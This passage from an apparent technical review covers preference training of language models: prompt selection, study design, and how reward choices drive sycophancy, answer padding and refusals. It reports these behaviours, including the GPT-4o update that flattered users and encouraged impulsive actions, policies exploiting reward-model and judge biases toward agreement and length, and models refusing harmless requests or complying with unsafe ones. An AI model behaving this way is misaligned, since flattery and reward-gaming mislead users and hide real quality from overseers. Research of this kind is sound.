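*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Shen and colleagues about low-scoring prompts. It studied models that learn from pairs of their own answers, and measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of several answers. Training on the hardest quarter of the prompts gave worse results than training on the same number of easier ones. Removing hard prompts helped, but ordering the prompts from easy to hard did not, nor did improving the chosen answers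 to the hard prompts.

A low score may mean different things in these two cases. ByteDance's reward model compared each answer with a good reference, so a low score suggested that the policy could still improve and had not learned to exploit the reward model. In self-play, a low average may mean that the policy cannot yet write a good answer, so it can only choose between bad ones. The studies also used different models and algorithms, so this explanation needs a direct test.

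Average reward is also a doubtful measure of difficulty in principle, because Bradley-Terry training lets the overall level of scores vary between prompts. However, *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* found that reward models with different losses and training data largely identified the same prompts as hard.

Difficulty depends on the policy as well. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, a tutor model adds constraints to prompts that are too easy for the policy. When the tutor used a larger model's answers to decide which prompts to change, it changed 47% of them rather than 28%, but the policy did worse. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) likewise argues that the useful prompts shift as the policy improves. Prompts chosen with one model can still help another. Shen and colleagues chose prompts with their smaller policy, and the larger one benefited.

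### New and reused prompts in Tülu 3

Ai2 tested several ways to expand the set of prompts for Tülu 3. These tests used DPO, so each new prompt also came with new answers and a new judgement. *Tulu 3* (2024) compares prompts already used in SFT with unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts gave slightly better results, and Ai2's best mixture contained both kinds. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, the reused prompts alone worked better than both kinds together.

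The variety of prompts mattered more than whether the model had seen them before. Adding distinct prompts improved several scores. Ai2 also enlarged UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by pairing the existing answers in more ways, without adding prompts. The average score barely changed, and performance fell slightly on some tests, including GSM8K.

Targeted prompts had mixed results. Ai2 made synthetic preference data for instruction following, mathematics and coding. The instruction-following set raised both the score on its target test and the overall average. The mathematics and coding sets did not improve scores even on their own target tests, and they slightly lowered the average. One possible reason is that the judge, GPT-4o, rated answers for general qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, which may not have separated correct solutions from plausible wrong ones.

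The best mix of prompts also depended on model size. Ai2's final mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model includes the targeted instruction-following set and leaves out about 83,000 unused WildChat prompts, while the mixture for the 70-billion-parameter model does the reverse.

### When a broad set is enough

If a set of prompts already covers most uses, choosing prompts more carefully may add little. The best and worst of the 14 mixtures that *Tulu 3* lists for the smaller model differ by only 1.7 points. One combination appears twice, with scores of 62.27 and 61.25, so much of that difference may be noise. Ivison and colleagues likewise found that adding mathematics and coding prompts to UltraFeedback did not improve the overall score.

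Selecting prompts may save computing time without improving the model. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), training on selected prompts gave about the same performance as training on the full pool. Selection also takes computing time, because the model must answer prompts that the developer may then discard. The paper's method reduced this computation by a factor of 3.7 to 9.1 by judging prompts from only the beginnings of answers.

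The objection is persuasive when a broad set of prompts already suits the reward model. It is weaker for large, unsorted collections, such as ByteDance's five million prompts, or for prompts that the reward model scores badly, such as those Amazon rejected. In both cases, much of the benefit came from leaving prompts out. A developer with limited time should therefore look first for prompts that harm training, by running short trials that track both the reward and abilities the training doesn't target.

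Adding targeted prompts is most likely to help when the existing set covers an intended use poorly, the policy already succeeds at that use some of the time, and the reward is accurate there. For example, a developer building a coach for nervous speakers could benefit greatly from adding a thousand requests for advice to a set made up mostly of programming questions, provided that the reward model can distinguish good coaching from flattery. The same addition would help little if the set already contained many such requests.

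## How component choices affect sycophancy, refusals and answer length

A model's average score can improve even as it becomes more likely to flatter users, refuse harmless requests or pad its answers. Each of these behaviors can start as a slight preference in the labels that optimization then strengthens.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users when they need correcting. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

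OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals with different weights, and it tests many small changes separately before combining them. The GPT‑4o update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

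Changes can combine like this even if their effects on the reward are additive. Suppose the user with the presentation says that good speakers never rehearse. The main reward is 0.6 higher for an answer that corrects this claim than for one that agrees with it. The reference model is equally likely to give either answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table shows the best policy after two invented changes that each reduce this difference in reward.

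| Changes to the reward | Lead of the correction | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| Thumbs reward only | 0.2 | 12% |
| Second change only | 0.3 | 5% |
| Both | −0.1 | 73% |

Adding up the two separate increases would predict agreement in about 16% of answers, far below the 73% that the combination produces.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The model did well on automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward, so a policy that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

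OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report any training runs that left out one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of information about the user without training any models. It sent 14 models messages designed to invite undue agreement, with and without a paragraph describing the user. A matching description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, so these figures do not estimate how often the problem occurs in real use, but they show that information about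 a user can increase sycophancy without any change in training.

### What the labels reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF. They fitted a logistic regression that used features of the answers, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, to predict which one people preferred. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Other things being equal, people somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they also favoured truthful ones.

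Agreement is often the right response, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined valid and invalid claims separately. A language model rated how strongly each answer agreed with the user. In the table, the gap is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
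|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When the answers differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Much of this preference is appropriate, since it is clear when the user makes a valid factual claim. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying because voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Even appropriate agreement could cause problems if a reward model learns to score agreement highly in general. The study audited the labels but did not train models on them, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

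In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest that labels favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. A user with a mistaken belief may well prefer the answer that shares it. Chatbot Arena voters and ChatGPT users who press the thumbs buttons usually judge answers to their own prompts. The result for invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but the overall gap is slightly larger in HH-RLHF, and the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions.

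### How optimization amplifies a slight preference

Shapira and colleagues prove a result that applies to any trait an answer can have. With a KL penalty, optimization makes the trait more common on a prompt exactly when answers with the trait have the higher average value of $\exp(r/\beta)$ under the starting policy. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores $\Delta$ more than every correcting answer. If the policy starts by agreeing with probability $p$ and ends with probability $p'$, then

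$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

Suppose labellers choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 7.4, so a policy that agreed in 30% of its answers now agrees in 76%. With the same labels but stronger optimization, at $\beta = 0.05$, it agrees in 96%.

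Training has little agreement to amplify if the policy almost never agrees with a false claim. At $\beta = 0.1$, a starting rate of 0.1% would rise only to about 0.7%. The reward can also favour correction when agreement is more likely to win most comparisons, because in the theory the reward depends on average log-odds rather than the number of wins. If agreement has a 55% chance of winning in each of nine comparisons and a 5% chance in a tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.11, so the reward favours correction.

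Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then used best-of-$n$ sampling on new answers from an instruction-tuned model. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on those where correcting answers had.

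That experiment directly supports the amplification step, because it changed only the strength of selection and kept the answer-writing model fixed. It does not show that training on a typical mix of prompts makes a model more sycophantic, since the reward favoured correction on most of these prompts. The researchers also found that a PPO-trained model was more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart, which is consistent with their theory but does not isolate the cause.

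One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. In the simplest case, the right penalty is $\Delta$, which keeps the policy's rate of agreement at its starting level. In practice, a developer would need to reliably detect both the false belief and the agreement. The policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing instead of open agreement.

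### Rubrics that reward agreement

Model judges can introduce the same bias through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics still rewarded agreement. The supportiveness rubric favoured answers that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. For each value, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO twice, once under a rubric that emphasised the value and once under a rubric that prioritised its opposite.

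The average difference in inappropriate agreement grew during training:

| Training step | Emphasised minus suppressed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.34 |
| 250 | +1.07 |
| 500 | +1.66 |
| 1,000 | +2.95 |

By step 250, the difference was positive for all 20 values. At the end of training, the policies trained on emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% with suppressed rubrics and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The largest difference was 6.0 points, for supportiveness.

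This controlled experiment on the judge's instructions gives good evidence that GRPO can amplify a bias in them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary rubrics, because the researchers deliberately chose values likely to favour sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions. The effect was also modest. Even the emphasised rubrics raised inappropriate agreement by only 2 points compared with the neutral judge, and the experiment tested only one small model.

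### Sycophancy before preference training

Some of a model's sycophancy may come from earlier stages of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage. Their first test measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The second measures agreement with a user's stated opinions, for which 50% is neutral. The third measures flattery and evasiveness in personal advice. In the table, higher scores mean more sycophancy. SmolLM3 had an extra training stage between the base (pretrained) model and SFT. After that stage, its score on the first test was only 24.5, so SFT raised the score, but it stayed below the base model's.

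| Test | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Objections | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Objections | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
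| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was 0.3 points. For OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with opinions came during RLVR, after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

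Yang and colleagues' evidence is strong for these three models but does not settle what happened to GPT-4o. The preference labels for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 came mainly from other models or a fixed rule, not from users rating answers to their own questions. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the SFT data came from models that had already had preference training. The SFT stage may therefore have passed on sycophancy that came from the preference labels used to train those earlier models.

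Preference data can also change sycophancy without containing any sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports DPO runs on neutral data, with answers from pairs of teacher models. The student's sycophancy correlated with the logarithm of the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates. This fits the formula for the ideal DPO policy, which depends on how much more common an answer is among chosen answers than among rejected ones. Checking a dataset for sycophantic answers would therefore miss part of its effect on sycophancy.

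### Helpfulness against harmlessness

A model can err by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who released HH-RLHF in 2022, collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two goals can conflict. If the nervous speaker asks for an email to frighten a rival out of presenting, a labeller judging helpfulness may prefer the most frightening draft, while one judging harmlessness prefers a refusal.

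A modest change in the data mixture can reverse what the model does on such requests. Suppose each kind of labeller makes the expected choice 90% of the time. If helpfulness labellers supply 60% of the judgements, the draft wins 58% of comparisons against a refusal. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that is equally likely to write the email or refuse, the best policy then writes it 96% of the time. If helpfulness labellers supply only 40%, the best policy refuses 96% of the time.

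Separate labels for helpfulness and safety reveal the conflict between them. In Xu and colleagues' runs on SafeRLHF, which has such labels, removing pairs whose responses did not differ in safety made the DPO-trained model safer. Training with DPO over several rounds matched PPO on safety but produced a much less helpful model, so developers need to measure both.

### Safety after training on Chatbot Arena votes

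Preference data can also make a model less safe, as Ivison and colleagues found when they trained Tülu 2 13B on Chatbot Arena votes.

| Training | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena 2023 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| PPO on Chatbot Arena 2023 | 79.4 | 49.7 |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena 2024 | 58.1 | 50.7 |

The safety score averages two tests, ToxiGen and XSTest. ToxiGen uses prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups. XSTest mixes 200 unsafe requests with 250 safe ones that can look similar, and it penalizes models that refuse too little or too much. A model that refused everything would get about 62 on XSTest and should write no hateful text, for an average of about 81. Excessive refusals therefore can't explain the scores of the Chatbot Arena models, which must have written more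 toxic text, complied with more unsafe requests, or both.

Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. The volunteers may also have voted against refusals, since people who make a request often prefer an answer to none. These explanations can't be separated using the average safety score alone. The DPO runs all used the same model and algorithm, so the fall in the score is good evidence that the dataset affected safety, but its prompts and answers may have contributed as well as its votes.

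Training on the same 2023 votes lowered the safety score by 24.5 points with DPO and 12.4 with PPO. On the four other datasets used to compare the algorithms, the safety scores of DPO and PPO differed by at most 0.7 points. The drop may have been smaller with PPO because PPO can reinforce an unsafe answer only if the policy generates it, and the SFT model seldom generated unsafe answers. DPO trains directly on the unsafe answers in the data. However, the DPO runs also used a weaker KL penalty ($\beta$ of 0.01, compared with 0.05) and made three passes through the data instead of one. These settings may have let DPO fit the votes more closely, so the comparison does not show that PPO is inherently safer.

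Preference labels that favour unsafe answers can undo a model's existing safety behaviour, but a reward model that is merely poor at judging safety seems to do less damage. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback ranked only 52.2% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly, barely better than chance. The policy trained against it still scored 91.8 on safety, the same as the SFT model. Labels that carry little information about safety may leave existing behaviour mostly unchanged.

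### Why answers get longer

The amplification that affects agreement also applies to length. Suppose the SFT model's answers to a prompt average 200 tokens, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation $s$ of 60. When one answer is 60 tokens longer than another, labellers choose it 55% of the time. If the reward model learns this preference as a straight line, each extra token adds $c = 0.20/60$, or about 0.0033, to the score. Optimization then raises the average length by

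$$\frac{c\,s^2}{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the average answer grows by about 120 tokens, to 320. The new policy's answer would be longer than the SFT model's about 92% of the time, although labellers preferred the longer answer only 55% of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$, the average would reach about 440 tokens. The labellers might find such answers tedious, but the reward model can't learn that from comparisons between much shorter ones.

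The closest controlled evidence for this amplification concerns formatting. Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer three section headings to two, and it then wrote 81 headings. Evidence on length is mostly observational. Lanchantin and colleagues attributed longer answers to their reward model's preference for length, and Amazon's developers also saw answers get longer without becoming more useful.

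Developers can first try to remove a preference for length from the data, for instance by dropping pairs of very unequal length, as LLM-jp-4's developers did. When Ivison and colleagues averaged HelpSteer's separate ratings, they left out the one for verbosity. Both methods take little effort, but the preference can persist if longer answers also get higher ratings for helpfulness. Filtering also discards pairs in which the longer answer was better.

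A length penalty in the reward is more direct. In the example, subtracting 0.0033 per token would cancel the growth exactly. The right size is hard to choose, because some long answers score well for containing more useful information, and too large a penalty would teach the policy to leave it out. Amazon reduced only the positive scores of overlong answers. Ivison and colleagues gave a reward of −10 to answers cut off at 1,024 tokens, which discourages extremely long answers but would have almost no effect on growth from 200 tokens to 320. Raising $\beta$ would also slow the growth, but it would weaken every improvement that the reward model encourages.

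Offline DPO has no separate reward to adjust, so developers may change the loss instead. DPO adds up log-ratios over all the tokens in an answer. If training raises each token's log-ratio by 0.01, a 300-token answer gains 3 and a 100-token answer gains only 1, so the loss is easier to reduce when the chosen answer is long. SimPO averages over tokens to remove this advantage. In a controlled test, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO did much worse without the averaging. But averaging does not remove the labellers' preference for length. Length corrections also did not stop overoptimization in other DPO-style methods. Developers using offline training may therefore need to correct both the data and the loss, while those using online training can adjust a length penalty as answers get longer.

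## Why the studies disagree: what they vary, tune and measure

Researchers disagree about which component matters most, though most of them ran careful experiments. They compared different ranges of options, tuned them to different degrees and scored the results on different tests, and each of these choices can change the ranking of components.

### How wide a range each study tried

A component looks more important when the options compared include bad ones. Ivison and colleagues tried 14 preference datasets, which gave overall scores up to 9.5 points apart. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, which made the model much less safe, the range falls to 4.8 points. The smaller figure is more relevant to a developer who would never have used those two.

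The 2024 study compared 14 datasets but only two algorithms, which also made the choice of dataset appear to matter more, but this explains only part of the difference. If datasets and algorithms mattered equally, with effects that followed the same normal distribution, the gap between the best and worst datasets would on average be about three times the gap between the two algorithms. In the study, the ratio was closer to 14.

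If a study counts an algorithm's settings as part of the algorithm, including poor settings can also make the algorithm's effect look very large. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on one dataset and changed only $\beta$ and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They rated the resulting models by Elo, a score calculated from wins and losses in direct comparisons. The best settings scored 295 points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's whole improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate, and the worst settings made the model worse than the SFT model.

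A fairer comparison uses only options a well-informed developer would consider. UltraFeedback and Nectar were the two best distinct datasets in the 2024 study. When cut to equal size, they differ by 2.6 points under DPO and 3.5 under PPO, while switching between DPO and PPO changes the score by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback and 0.3 on Nectar. The choice of dataset still matters more than the choice of algorithm, but by much less than it does over the full range. To settle the question more generally, researchers could choose a few leading datasets and a few well-tuned algorithms before seeing results, then compare the average gap between the datasets with the average gap between the algorithms.

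### What each improvement costs

A developer with a fixed budget needs to know how much training time each point of improvement takes. On UltraFeedback, PPO took Ivison and colleagues about 82 hours, including training the reward model, compared with nine for DPO, and scored 1.2 points higher. Switching from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback under DPO raised the score by 3.2 points with no extra training time, because both datasets were public and the researchers had cut them to the same size.

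The comparison changes if the developer has to pay for the labels. Geng and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o's ratings cost just under four cents per prompt, so labels for a dataset the size of UltraFeedback would cost about $2,250. At the $3 per GPU-hour that Li assumes, the same money would rent ten GPUs for 75 hours. PPO's extra 73 hours occupied a large cluster of TPUs, so they probably cost more than GPT-4o's labels would have. Human labels could cost more than the extra TPU time. If a labeller earned $20 an hour and took five minutes per pair, the same number of labels would cost about $100,000.

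A developer also pays for labels only once and can reuse them in many training runs, and other developers can use them for free if they are public. Online sampling costs money in every run.

Li reports GPU-hours for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so readers can compare methods by GPU-hours per point gained on GSM8K. The figures cover training time only.

| Training | GPU-hours | Gain over the starting model | GPU-hours per point |
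|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.23 | 23.2 | 0.010 |
| DPO | 0.33 | 17.9 | 0.018 |
| GRPO | 2.8 | 26.8 | 0.10 |

GRPO uses ten times as many GPU-hours per point as SFT, but this average understates the compute needed for the last few points. Choosing GRPO over SFT takes about 2.6 more GPU-hours and gains 3.6 points, or 0.7 GPU-hours for each extra point. The extra compute still costs less than $8 in total, so a developer might reasonably ignore the cost at this model size. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO took 6.1 GPU-hours and scored lower than DPO, which took 0.07.

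Published costs usually cover only the final run. A useful comparison would also include the price of labels, failed runs and the search for good settings, which can cost more than the final run.

### Whether each method had the same tuning

Ivison and colleagues could have tried DPO with nine different settings in the time they needed for one PPO run. Giving two algorithms the same number of trials is therefore very different from giving them the same computing time. Spangher and colleagues say they fixed the compute budget for each algorithm, but they fixed the number of settings to try.

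Tuning can change whether PPO or DPO performs better. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, PPO did worse than DPO before they tuned PPO and better afterwards.

The same problem makes it hard to reconcile Ivison and colleagues, who found PPO slightly ahead of DPO, with Spangher and colleagues, who found it well behind. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, which may have helped it. The lowest learning rate in their planned search worked best for DPO on all three tasks and for PPO on two. Even lower rates might have worked better, and nobody knows which algorithm would have gained more from a wider search.

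The length of a run can also matter. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that PPO reached high accuracy sooner with a higher learning rate but then fluctuated more, while a lower rate gave slower, steadier progress. A researcher who stops early may therefore prefer settings that would do worse in a longer run.

Comparisons of datasets also need separate tuning for each dataset. Mahadik and colleagues tried the same nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ on UltraFeedback and on Dolci, the preference data from OLMo 3. For models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the combination that worked best on Dolci was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. Djuhera and colleagues used fixed settings, so some of the differences they found may come from how well those settings suited each dataset. But Mahadik and colleagues ran each combination only once,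 so part of the reversal could be chance.

DPO was less sensitive in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), where changing the learning rate or $\beta$ made only a modest difference. The task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and each preference pair contrasted the correct label with the incorrect one. A badly tuned model has fewer ways to go wrong on such a task than in open-ended chat.

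Some researchers prefer to test each method with its default settings, since many developers will use them. This is a fair test of what a developer can expect without tuning, but it penalises methods that are hard to set up. A claim that the loss makes no difference therefore needs support from tuned runs as well as default ones. *ξ-DPO* argues that SimPO's two settings make it hard to set up, and replaces them with one that the developer calculates from the data before training.

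Fair tuning need not take a great deal of compute. Mahadik and colleagues ranked their settings about 30% of the way through training, and the correlation between that ranking and the final one was between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the settings that led at that point also finished best, while the best settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model finished worst. Trying nine settings for 30% of a run each takes as much compute as 2.7 full runs. The DPO loss on held-out pairs takes even less compute to measure, but its correlation with overall test performance was only 0.14.

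### What the tests reward

In the 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues, PPO's lead over DPO depends on which instruction-following test is used. PPO scored 3.4 points higher on average on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to do better on the first AlpacaEval as well. But its average gain across all three tests was only 0.1 points, so it must have scored about 3 points or more below DPO on IFEval, the only one not judged by a language model. In Interconnects, Lambert mentions private claims from industry that PPO beats DPO by well over 5% on average, and points out that these claims do not include the names of the tests.

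Language models used as judges tend to pick longer answers, even when the extra text adds little, so a policy can win more comparisons by writing more. Length-controlled scoring is meant to remove this advantage. It fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, with one term for the difference in length, and uses the model to estimate how often the policy would win if both answers were equally long.

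Suppose each extra 100 tokens raises the log-odds of winning by 0.4. Policy A writes answers 100 tokens longer than the opponent's and wins 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of about 0.4. Policy B writes answers as long as the opponent's and wins 55%. Removing the effect of length lowers policy A's win rate to about 50% and keeps policy B's at 55%, so the order reverses. If policy A's extra text was useful, though, the correction also removes credit for some real quality.

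Length control removes the credit a policy gets for long answers without penalizing them, so a policy that writes good but tiresome answers can still score well. Lambert noticed that the PPO models from the 2024 study did well on length-controlled AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy".

Researchers now often combine several checks. Mahadik and colleagues used length-controlled AlpacaEval and three other chat tests, and scored the answers with two judges. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports answer length alongside win rate. One of its DPO variants won 60.3% of comparisons with ordinary DPO while writing answers 2.5% shorter, so longer answers cannot explain the result. An earlier variant, $\beta$-DPO, won 57.6%. With 224 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.3 points, which is too large to rank the two variants.

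The choice of judge may matter less than the choice of test. Mahadik and colleagues used two judges, which ranked nine combinations of settings almost identically for models of 1.7 billion parameters or more, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. The correlation was −0.27 at 0.6 billion parameters, perhaps because the answers were too similar to tell apart. But two judges can agree because they share a bias. Researchers could test for this by having people judge the same answers, including some padded without adding information.

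The chat tests also agreed fairly well with one another about which settings were best. Tests with fixed answers, such as GSM8K and TruthfulQA, hardly agreed, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.27. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate for the fixed-answer tests was five times the best one for chat. A study that uses GSM8K and a study that uses win rates can therefore recommend different recipes without either being wrong. More data will not settle that disagreement, because a developer has to decide which abilities matter.

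### Differences smaller than the noise

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the answers that the policy samples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so the same recipe with a different seed produces a slightly different model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this variation by changing only the seed. On a test with 1,000 questions, the choice of questions creates an error of about 3.4 points either way. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large, so error bars based only on the number of questions would have missed most of the uncertainty.

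*Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward designs using three seeds each, and the results varied enough to show that the comparison was unreliable. The measured effect was −0.070, +0.046 and +0.110 under one design and between +0.063 and +0.110 under the other. With one run of each, a researcher could have reported a large advantage for the second design, no difference, or an advantage for the first.

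This variation is much larger in some studies than in others. The table's DPO figures come from Li, and its figures for reinforcement learning on code come from *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026).

| Training | Test | Seeds | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1.5B model | GSM8K | 3 | 0.6 |
| DPO, 1.5B model, in the comparison of 20 losses | GSM8K | 5 | 2.3 |
| DPO, 3B model | GSM8K | 2 | 2.0 |
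| Reinforcement learning on code, 7B model | LiveCodeBench | 3 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on code, 32B model | LiveCodeBench | 3 | 0.2–0.5 |

Li's two estimates differ by a factor of almost four, even for the same loss, model size and test. Two or three seeds give only a rough idea of the variation.

Li's first attempt to measure how much results vary between random seeds failed because of a software fault. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training examples and divides them among processors, has its own seed, which stays at zero unless the developer changes it. Li's code changed the main seed between runs but not the sampler's. Almost every supposed repeat of an offline method therefore started from the same parameters, trained on the same examples in the same order and produced the same model. For example, DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with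 all three seeds.

After correcting the fault, Li repeated the DPO runs and got 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. The original score, which had looked perfectly repeatable, was higher than all three. SimPO's original 43.4% was also higher than all of its repeats, which ranged from 36.9% to 41.1%. In the comparison of 20 loss functions, Li says that 12 of the loss functions ended with identical training losses for all five seeds, yet reports some variation in accuracy for every one. That is hard to explain if the trained models were the same. Other researchers can check for this fault by comparing results from two seeds. If the results match to the last decimal place, the seed probably isn't changing anything.

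To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ between two recipes at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

$$n = 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each, where $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds. Ivison and colleagues found an average gain of 0.7 points from PPO. Confirming a gain of that size on a single dataset would take 12 runs of each algorithm if the deviation were 0.6 points, and about 170 if it were 2.3.

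Testing adds noise of its own. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a ranking that changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. A trained model that samples its answers can also get different scores when retested. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports a typical deviation of 1.5 points between repeated tests of AI agents. At that level, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine tests of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Repeating the test does not reduce the variation between training runs, so researchers need to repeat the training too.

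### A better experiment

A factorial study could address most of these problems at once. With two settings for each of the four components and three seeds for each combination, it would take 48 runs. Every run would contribute to the estimate of every main effect, because each component would have one setting in 24 runs and the other setting in the remaining 24. If the deviation between seeds is 0.6 points, the standard error of a main effect is

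$$0.6 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{24} + \tfrac{1}{24}} \approx 0.17.$$

The factorial study would have an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of about half a point. Spreading the 48 runs over a baseline and four recipes that each change one component would give a standard error of about 0.27 for each component's effect, and could not measure interactions. In the factorial study, an interaction, measured as the difference between two gains, would have a standard error of 0.35, so only an interaction of about a full point would have the same 80% chance of being detected. If the standard deviation were really 2.3 points, these standard errors and detectable effects would be almost four times as large.

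Offline DPO does not fit this design because it has no separate reward model or training prompts to vary. The eight planned combinations that include it would amount to only two recipes, one for each preference dataset. Online DPO avoids this problem because researchers can give it the same reward model and prompts as PPO, and equally fresh answers.

Offline DPO could still be an extra comparison. Six more runs, three on each dataset, would show how much a developer gains by moving from offline to online DPO. That gain would combine the effects of using answers generated during training and using a separate reward model. Another six runs could distinguish the two effects by training offline on pairs that the starting model generated and the reward model ranked.

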